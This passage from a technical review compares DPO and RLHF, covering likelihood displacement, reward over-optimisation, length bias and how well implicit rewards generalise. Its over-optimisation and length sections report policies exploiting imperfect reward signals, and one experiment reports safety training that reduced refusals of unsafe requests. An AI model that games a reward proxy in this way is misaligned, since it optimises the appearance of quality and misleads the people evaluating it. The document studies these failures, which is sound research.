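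The three-response example favours RLHF by assuming a perfect reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also covers cases where the reward model is imperfect. It scores each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and again assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
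|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may not |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

Most of the proofs use small examples with the same structure as the one above. The example for a weak policy again uses probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1), but the first two responses have a reward of 1 and the third has a reward of 0. With equal counts, the first response's wins over the third push θ up and the second's wins push it down by the same amount, so DPO stays at θ = 0 for any β and scores 0.67. With β = 0.1, classic RLHF moves θ to about 10 or −10, so the policy nearly always gives the same good response and scores 0.89. Gopalan and colleagues object that this example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward.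 The example shows DPO failing to improve the policy, while theirs shows DPO making it worse.

DPO does better than classic RLHF when the reward model is limited instead of the policy. Suppose the reward model must score the third response halfway between the other two, while the policy can take any form. The same cancellation now happens in the reward model, which learns equal scores for all three responses. With no difference in reward to optimise, reinforcement learning returns the reference model. DPO fits the preferences exactly, splits nearly all the probability between the two good responses, and scores 0.96.

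When both classes are too weak but match, DPO and RLHF reach the same compromise policy. Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs sampled from the current policy, can outperform both. The study's example has three responses with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, keeps θ between −2 and 2, and sets β to 1. With equal counts of each pair, DPO stops at θ ≈ 0.76, where the expected reward is 15.8, because the second response's wins over the third lower θ. In online DPO, the first response becomes more common as θ rises, so the second and third are compared less often and have less effect on θ. Training therefore continues until θ reaches its limit of 2, where the expected reward is 21.0.

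Fresh samples don't always help. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the study found numerically that DPO and online DPO both ended at θ = 0, where the expected reward is 8, while the best available policies reach 10.6. Online DPO ended there even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

If the reward and policy classes don't match, the study proves only that each method can outperform the other in some cases. In one construction, a richer reward model leads RLHF to a worse policy than DPO, but the two scores differ by less than 0.00001. Such examples rule out a general ranking of the methods but don't show how large the differences are in practice.

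The study argues that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only needs to score finished responses, but a policy must also represent the value of each unfinished one, as in the token-by-token reading of DPO. That value also depends on the reference model, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. The argument is plausible, but it concerns only what the networks can represent, and a reward model trained on few comparisons may still be the weaker part of the system.

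### Sparse rewards and limited data

The same difference in complexity can affect how many comparisons each method needs, even when both models can represent their targets. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows this with responses of two tokens. The first token has d numerical features, but only a much smaller number, k, affect its reward. The study gives both learners the correct parameters for the second token, so they only have to learn about the first.

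The reward model needs only k non-zero weights. The policy's preference for a first token must also reflect the value of what could follow it, and in this construction that value can depend on all d features, which makes the problem dense.

The reward learner exploits the sparsity by adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. With n comparisons, its error is at most of order √(k log d / n), with high probability. DPO's error is at least of order d/n in the worst case. Both bounds concern the same quantity, the squared error in the reward difference between the two responses, averaged over the pairs in the data:

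average of [ (r*(y⁺) − r*(y⁻)) − (r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)) ]²

Here r* is the true reward and r̂ is the learned one, whether explicit or implicit. Setting constants aside, the bound for the reward learner is smaller only when

n < d² / (k log d)

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the limit is about 14,500 comparisons. At 4,000 comparisons, the upper bound for the reward learner is 0.13 and the lower bound for DPO is 0.25. At 100,000, they are 0.026 and 0.010, so the bounds no longer prove an advantage for either method. The theorem also requires the number of comparisons, n, to be at least of order d, the number of features, so it proves a gap between the methods only for a middle range of dataset sizes.

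The range is even narrower for the quality of the final policy. The study bounds RLHF's shortfall in quality by the fourth root of (k log d)/n and DPO's by d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Without these factors, RLHF's bound is smaller than DPO's only up to about 2,400 comparisons in the same example.

The advantage also depends on the penalty, which classic RLHF doesn't use when fitting its reward model. For fitting without the penalty, the study cites an upper bound of order d/n, the same order as DPO's lower bound. The DPO bound also rests on the assumption that DPO must learn the dense part from the comparisons. In this example the dense part follows from the features and the reference model, so a modified DPO could calculate it and apply the same penalty to the rest. The result shows that a separate reward model makes it easier to take advantage of a reward's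 simplicity, but it doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF needs less data than DPO.

In the study's experiment on this point, the researchers trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful responses. Explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers didn't measure whether the reward was sparse, so something else could have caused the gap.

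### What the examples imply for large models

The projection result holds for any policy class and any β. In the three-response example, β changes only the size of θ, so DPO's error has the same direction even when β is small. AuxDPO's guarantee, however, requires a large β, and the usual value of 0.1 in DPO training allows the policy to move well beyond the region where the approximation is reliable.

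Real datasets also differ from the example in that most exact pairs appear only once, so a single pair can't dominate by repetition. The weighting probably acts through groups of similar pairs that affect the same parameters, such as many comparisons in which the longer response wins.

The largest unknown is how far a modern language model is from representing the ideal policy, which neither study measured. Counting parameters proves that a model cannot represent the ideal policy for some rewards, but the rewards that describe human preferences may be much easier to approximate than arbitrary ones.

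*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* tested its cases on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. An existing harmlessness scorer served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure each policy's real performance. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block of layers and its scoring head. They repeated each experiment three times, and the results followed the theory:

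- With a perfect reward and a weakened policy, RLHF beat online DPO.
- With a weakened reward model and a full policy, online DPO beat RLHF.
- With both weakened, online DPO won again, which the researchers attributed to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

These experiments show that the cases can predict the winner in a real network when researchers deliberately limit one part of it. They don't show which limitation is more common in ordinary training. The RLHF runs also used a regression loss instead of PPO to make training more stable. When neither part was limited, RLHF still gained a clear advantage as the researchers increased the reward scale, even though both methods have the same optimum in that case. The study attributes this to differences in how online DPO approaches the optimum. A gap between trained models is therefore not enough to diagnose misspecification.

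The same caution applies to the study's claim that DPO beat PPO in an earlier film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues because the reward model was weak. In that experiment, DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward, so a weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation.

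## What happens to a model's outputs as DPO training goes on?

During DPO training, the chosen responses often become less likely even though the loss keeps falling. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

The loss permits this because it depends only on the margin, the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses. Take a pair in which both responses begin with a probability of 0.10:

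| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rejected response | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| All other responses | 0.80 | 0.945 |
| Loss with β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.585 |

The chosen response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has dropped. But a probability of 0.145 has moved to responses that nobody compared. The loss doesn't depend on whether these responses are better or much worse than the chosen one.

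A small fall in probability can be part of the ideal outcome, as it was for B in the earlier example with responses A, B and C. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse.

### Pairs that are too similar

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on long responses or on the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues produced it with a single prompt and one-token responses. The prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

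| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No"; "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because "yes" means the same thing with different capitalization or a leading space. In the other two cases, the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, and some of the probability goes to tokens with the opposite meaning.

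This happens because of how a model computes its logits. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's logit. When the responses are single tokens, DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two unembeddings share, and the logit rises for every token whose unembedding points in the remaining direction.

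Suppose one entry of each token's unembedding vector measures agreement, with values of −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden embedding towards agreement, because −1 minus −2 is positive. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.80 for "No", 0.15 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", increasing this entry of the hidden embedding by one changes them to 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but "Yes" has become six times as likely.

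With longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and assumes very small training steps, so the researchers tested whether a higher score predicts more displacement in real networks. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The chosen responses fell further in probability in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier proposal for finding harmful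 pairs, did not predict displacement.

Part of the score's success may come from response length. Nearly all products of hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a long rejected response raises the score. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses, and pairs with low scores had longer chosen ones. The researchers used a length-corrected version of the score in their next experiment.

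### Safety training that reduced refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to other responses, and if both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one.

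After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The researchers had not also asked the models to be helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the fall.

Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the prompts had two refusals as their pair. Like the pair "No" and "Never", these pairs train the model to prefer one refusal to another, and both refusals can lose probability to compliant responses. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two harmful responses. Displacement occurred here even though the models had written the responses themselves.

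### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain displacement by tracking how each training step affects responses outside the preference pair. They split the effect into three factors: the size and direction of the loss gradient, the similarity between the network's representations of the trained response and the other response, and the model's current probabilities.

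The third factor produces the "squeezing effect". When training lowers a token's probability, the logits of all other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them rises most. The table shows how one step of size 1 changes the logits of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
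| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Although D's probability was only 0.01, pushing it down also moves probability from B and C to A. Pushing down A, which was already likely, spreads probability over the alternatives. Rejected responses written by other models tend to contain tokens that, like D, are unlikely under the policy, which is one reason to train on the policy's own samples.

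The example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected tokens followed the same text and training could move each logit separately, the two pushes would cancel for every other token, and the chosen token would become more likely. Once the two responses diverge, however, their later tokens follow different text, so the pushes no longer fully cancel. Ren and Sutherland accept that the effect is more complicated when both pushes act on whole responses.

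Ren and Sutherland's experiments nevertheless show the predicted pattern. They trained six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones, all of which became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Concentrating probability in this way strengthens a model's existing tendencies, and they suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

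*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which lowers the probability of responses with negative advantages, similarly to DPO's effect on rejected responses. It also derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

### Whether falling probabilities do harm

Chosen responses can lose probability while a model improves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. These responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so

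average of log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] ≈ −KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The right-hand side is zero at the start and is never positive, so the average must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In experiments on Reddit summaries, win rates rose as this average fell, then declined once it had fallen far enough.

This average doesn't show where the probability went, and the same fall could accompany better summaries or fewer refusals, so developers need to read what the model writes. They also need to check what level the fall started from. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose early in DPO training and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected responses reached −25. The chosen responses had lost only part of an earlier gain, since a positive implicit reward means that they were still more likely than under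 the reference model. The study nonetheless presents the drop as displacement.

### Remedies for displacement

One remedy is to use the CHES score to remove the pairs most likely to cause trouble. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their safety pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. The method therefore discarded at least 85% of the data, most of it pairs of two refusals or two harmful responses. Discarding so much may be harder to justify when the pairs concern many different qualities.

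Another remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response, −log π(y⁺ | x), to the DPO loss. In the example at the start of this section, halving the chosen response's probability raises the SFT term by 0.693 and lowers the DPO loss by only 0.108, so the change would increase the combined loss if the SFT term had a weight above about 0.16. In the safety experiment, adding the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

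Ren and Sutherland instead changed the stage before DPO, fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely when DPO began pushing them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, winning 47% of comparisons according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Two passes later, these win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

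More recent proposals change the loss or the order of the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties that assign a value to each ratio of policy probability to reference probability. It proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if this value isn't lowest at a ratio below 1, though this condition isn't known to be sufficient. Its own loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and remained competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, but the main experiments used only one model and one dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, introduces them through a curriculum, and it outperformed both an added SFT term and DPOP in experiments with Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback.

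### Over-optimisation

Displacement concerns the probabilities of particular responses, whereas over-optimisation concerns the quality of what the model writes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in classic RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. At first both scores rose, but later the large model's score fell while the small model's continued to rise.

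With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the large model's score:

- **Reinforcement learning:** score = d (a − b log d)
- **Best-of-n sampling:** score = d (a − b d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The constants a and b differ between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the location of the peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20. Gao and colleagues found that a could stay the same for reward models of every size, while b changed smoothly with size, and that larger reward models gave higher peaks. A larger policy gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

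They also found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from the starting model but didn't improve the true score at a given distance, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates first rose as KL divergence from the reference model increased, then fell. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, most of the runs that moved far from the reference model did best after a quarter of the data, so over-optimisation doesn't require repeated passes over the same pairs.

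The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for the peak and decline than for the exact formula. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. Win rates declined less with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a fixed target margin and penalises overshooting it, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

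Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the problem to preferences that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose one judgement favours response A over response B, another favours B over A, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also makes A and B equally likely. The policy can therefore give each a probability of 0.5, or give nearly all the probability to a third response that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, the trained policies moved substantial probability to unseen sequences, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. Over-optimisation can thus result from displacement, as the model increasingly produces responses whose quality nobody has judged.

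### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, and replace it with one based on the chi-squared divergence. Both divergences depend on t, the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. KL divergence averages log t over the policy's responses, whereas chi-squared divergence averages t − 1. A response that becomes 100 times as likely contributes 4.6 to the first average and 99 to the second.

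If the penalty is the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence, DPO's implicit reward becomes β(t + log t) instead of β log t. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its original probability. To express an 88% preference, standard DPO must multiply the chosen response's probability by 485 million, as calculated earlier, which is impossible unless the response was extremely unlikely to begin with. With the extra term, a factor of about 18 is enough.

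Huang and colleagues change only one line of DPO and prove a guarantee against over-optimisation. The guarantee requires the data to cover only the responses of one good policy, not those of every policy that training might reach. But the term they add acts mainly on responses that gain probability. The log term still falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so the policy can keep widening the margin by making rejected responses less likely.

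### Longer responses

A policy can exploit simple patterns in the data. For example, people often choose the longer of two responses, so a policy can raise the implicit reward of many chosen responses at once by favouring length. According to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, earlier work by Park and colleagues showed that DPO-trained models wrote longer and longer responses as training continued, while their win rates eventually stopped improving.

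Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation in reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when the KL divergence from the reference model was small. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

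Correcting the loss for length improved length-controlled win rates, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The corrected model also did worse than the standard one at small KL divergences. Length is therefore only one of the patterns that DPO can exploit.

### Better ranking, worse writing

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy's ability to rank responses and the quality of its writing improve together. They trained Qwen2.5-7B at different strengths of regularisation on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the KL divergence increased, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the reference model, as judged by GPT-5.2, peaked and then fell. With GRPO, the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested.

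The comparison covers separate runs with different settings, so it doesn't trace one model through training. In a single DPO run that the researchers used to compare costs, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%, so good settings can avoid most of the decline. DPO achieved higher win rates than GRPO at similar, small KL divergences. GRPO might eventually have declined too, as PPO did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, if the researchers had let the model move further from the reference model.

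Ultra-DPO is a proposed method that continues training on human preferences while the policy also generates new responses. It uses the implicit reward to select which of these responses to encourage, so it needs no separate reward model. On HH-RLHF, it reached a win rate of 87.8%, compared with 84.3% for DPO and 81.6% for GRPO.

However, the implicit reward is a weak guide to the quality of the policy's own responses. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reward's ranking of two new responses 60% of the time early in training and 55% at the end, perhaps partly because the responses had become harder to tell apart. Ultra-DPO can also over-optimise if it gives the new responses too much weight. With a weight of 0.03, the win rate remained at 87.8%, but with 0.05 it fell from a peak of 86.9% to 54.9%, and with 0.10 it ended at 2.2%.

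*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why a policy's skill at ranking responses may not match its skill at writing them. The policy can rank responses just by assigning probabilities to text it is given, but when it writes, it must continue from its own earlier tokens, so a poor opening can spoil the rest. DPO's implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens, so in a long response the many later tokens can outweigh the few at the start.

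To test how much openings matter, researchers cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had models complete them, and scored the completions with a reward model. Completions that began with the opening of the chosen response scored higher than those that began with the opening of the rejected one, even when the opening was short. The difference grew with longer openings but eventually levelled off.

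Their remedy, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. They compared it with two other changes to the loss, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides a response's log-probability by its length and uses no reference model.

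| Change to training | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| D²PO: gives early tokens more weight | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| SamPO: uses a random subset of tokens to reduce length bias | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| POET: cuts both responses to equal length | 24.7% | 24.2% |

For DPO, these results fit an explanation based on length better than one based on openings. SamPO achieved most of POET's gain without emphasising early tokens, while D²PO emphasises them and achieved little. Length can't explain everything, because POET also improved SimPO, which already adjusts for length.

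POET helped most in safety training, where the first few words often determine whether a response is a refusal. The Mistral model's share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 45.2% to 82.1%. The benefits were less consistent for models that had already received instruction training. For one version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, the length-corrected win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

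Cutting a response can also remove the part that made it better. In one SimPO experiment, 93.8% of pairs kept their original ranking after the cut, and POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points. In two others, at least 98.5% of pairs kept their ranking, and POET raised the win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points. Xiao, Chen and colleagues warn that the method may not suit mathematics, where the last few tokens can determine whether an answer is correct.

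## Does DPO's implicit reward judge new responses as well as a separate reward model?

A DPO-trained policy can also judge responses, because its implicit reward gives every response a score. Developers can use these scores to rank responses that no annotator has seen, for instance to label pairs for another round of training. In most tests, the scores are less accurate than those of an explicit reward model, although the results depend on how the new responses differ from the training data. If the two were equally accurate, there would be little reason to train a separate reward model.

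### Two scores from one network

Researchers can make an unusually fair comparison between DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model, because both can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. They then differ only in how the network turns a response into a score.

An explicit reward model takes the hidden embedding at the end of the response, h(x, y), and multiplies it by a list of learned weights, u:

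explicit reward = u · h(x, y)

The implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, also depends on hidden embeddings, but only through the probabilities they give to the tokens in the response.

### The gap on new datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward on HH-RLHF, on UltraFeedback and on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table shows how often the chosen response scored higher, averaged over the three training datasets.

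| Starting model | Same dataset: explicit | Same dataset: implicit | New datasets: explicit | New datasets: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

When the test data came from the same dataset as the training data, the separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in 52% of the comparisons, so neither had a clear advantage. On new datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. The implicit reward's accuracy on those datasets was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

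A new dataset can change the prompts, the responses and the annotators at once, so Lin and colleagues ran two more experiments with Gemma-2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 then compared. The explicit reward was more accurate in both.

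Results on individual datasets were more mixed than the averages. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 combinations of training dataset and new dataset, but never by more than 1.3 points. The researchers chose the training settings for each kind of reward separately, so DPO made two passes through the data and the explicit model made one. The comparison is therefore realistic for developers, who would tune both methods, but less useful for finding the cause of the gap.

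### How one update affects other responses

To look for the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculated how a training step on one pair changes the reward of a different response in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that the hidden embeddings stay fixed, so training changes only the weights u in the explicit model and the tokens' unembeddings in the implicit one.

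For an explicit reward model, a small step of size η changes the reward of a new response by

η w × h(new) · [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ]

where w is the probability the model currently gives to people preferring the rejected response. The new response gains reward if its hidden embedding is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Hidden embeddings tend to reflect meaning, so the gain can reach a response that shares no words with the chosen one.

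The implicit reward works differently. Suppose the chosen response is the single token "yes", the rejected one is "no", and "sure" and "nope" are also possible. Suppose also that one entry of the explicit model's hidden embedding measures agreement, with values of 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −1 for "no" and −0.9 for "nope". The table shows how one small training step changes each reward, in arbitrary units that differ between the two columns.

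| Response | Probability | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.50 | +0.65 | +2.0 |
| sure | 0.30 | −0.35 | +1.8 |
| no (rejected) | 0.15 | −1.35 | −2.0 |
| nope | 0.05 | −0.35 | −1.8 |

The explicit model learns to give "sure" a higher reward than "nope", although neither appeared in its training data. In the implicit model, "sure" and "nope" lose the same amount of reward, because the training step changes only the unembeddings of "yes" and "no". The rewards for "sure" and "nope" fall only because the four probabilities must add up to one.

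In longer responses, every token of the new response interacts with every token of the training pair. Each interaction contributes the product of the two hidden embeddings that precede the tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = m − p − q + s

Here m is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. p is the probability the model would give the new response's token at the training token's position, and q is the probability it would give the training token at the new token's position. The last term, s, measures how much the model's predictions at the two positions overlap. Training adds the contributions from the chosen response and subtracts those from the rejected one.

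The coefficient ρ is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it is most likely to be negative if either token could easily have replaced the other, as synonyms can. For "yes" and "sure" in the example, ρ is 0 − 0.30 − 0.50 + 0.365 = −0.435. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the implicit reward of another response that means the same thing.

The assumption that hidden embeddings stay fixed matters. The earlier example with "No", "Never" and "Yes" instead moved the hidden embedding and kept the unembeddings fixed, and there a push towards agreement did raise other tokens that express agreement. Real training changes both. Razin, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this adds further terms, which depend on the network's architecture, and rely on experiments to show that these terms don't cancel the effect.

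### A theorem about unseen tokens

They also proved that the two kinds of reward can generalise very differently even when both fit the training data perfectly. Their Theorem 2 makes these assumptions:

- The hidden embeddings stay fixed during training.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Some setting of the weights u, and some setting of the unembeddings, ranks every training pair correctly.
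- Training uses gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size, and the reference model is the model at the start of training.

The test pairs may use any prompts, but their responses must be single tokens that never appeared as responses in training. Under these conditions, both losses fall towards zero and both models learn to rank every training pair correctly. However, the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. The unembeddings of the unseen tokens never change, so the two responses in each test pair always have equal implicit rewards, and a tie counts as half correct.

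The explicit model's accuracy depends on the hidden embeddings. Its weights gradually turn towards the direction of u*, the shortest list of weights that satisfies

u* · [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ] ≥ 1 for every training pair

After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that u* ranks correctly. That could be every test pair if the embeddings separate good responses from bad ones in a consistent direction, or very few if they don't. The theorem therefore shows that an explicit model can generalise to unseen tokens, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

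The implicit reward's failure also depends on the responses being new. Razin, Lin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

### A test with paraphrases

The researchers tested the prediction without freezing any part of the network. They trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four chosen responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 statements, then tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases.

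| Test responses | Statements | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | From training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | From training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. The implicit reward almost always scored disagreement above agreement once the wording changed.

The wording of the paraphrases may explain why the ranking reversed instead of becoming random. Both paraphrases of agreement began with "My response would be", and both paraphrases of disagreement with "I lean toward". In training, the only responses that began with "My" were rejected ones. An implicit reward that had learned to penalise this opening would rank every paraphrased pair incorrectly. This would still support the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, but accuracy could have been much higher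 with different paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly despite the same misleading opening.

### New wording and new domains

The main experiments used ordinary preference data and six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained one set of rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. They used the same step size and number of passes for both kinds of reward, and both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly.

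GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish to create a token-level shift for the models trained on UltraFeedback. For a domain shift, these models were tested on mathematics and code. For the models trained on RewardMATH, the token-level shift was mathematics from RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, and the domain shift was code and general chat.

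| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results for token-level shifts match the theory. Among the UltraFeedback variants, paraphrasing produced the widest gap, with accuracies of 68.7% and 57.9%, while the translations produced gaps of 3 to 5 points. The paraphrases seem to have been sound. The researchers read 40 and found 39 valid, and GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of the 400 as possibly changing the meaning.

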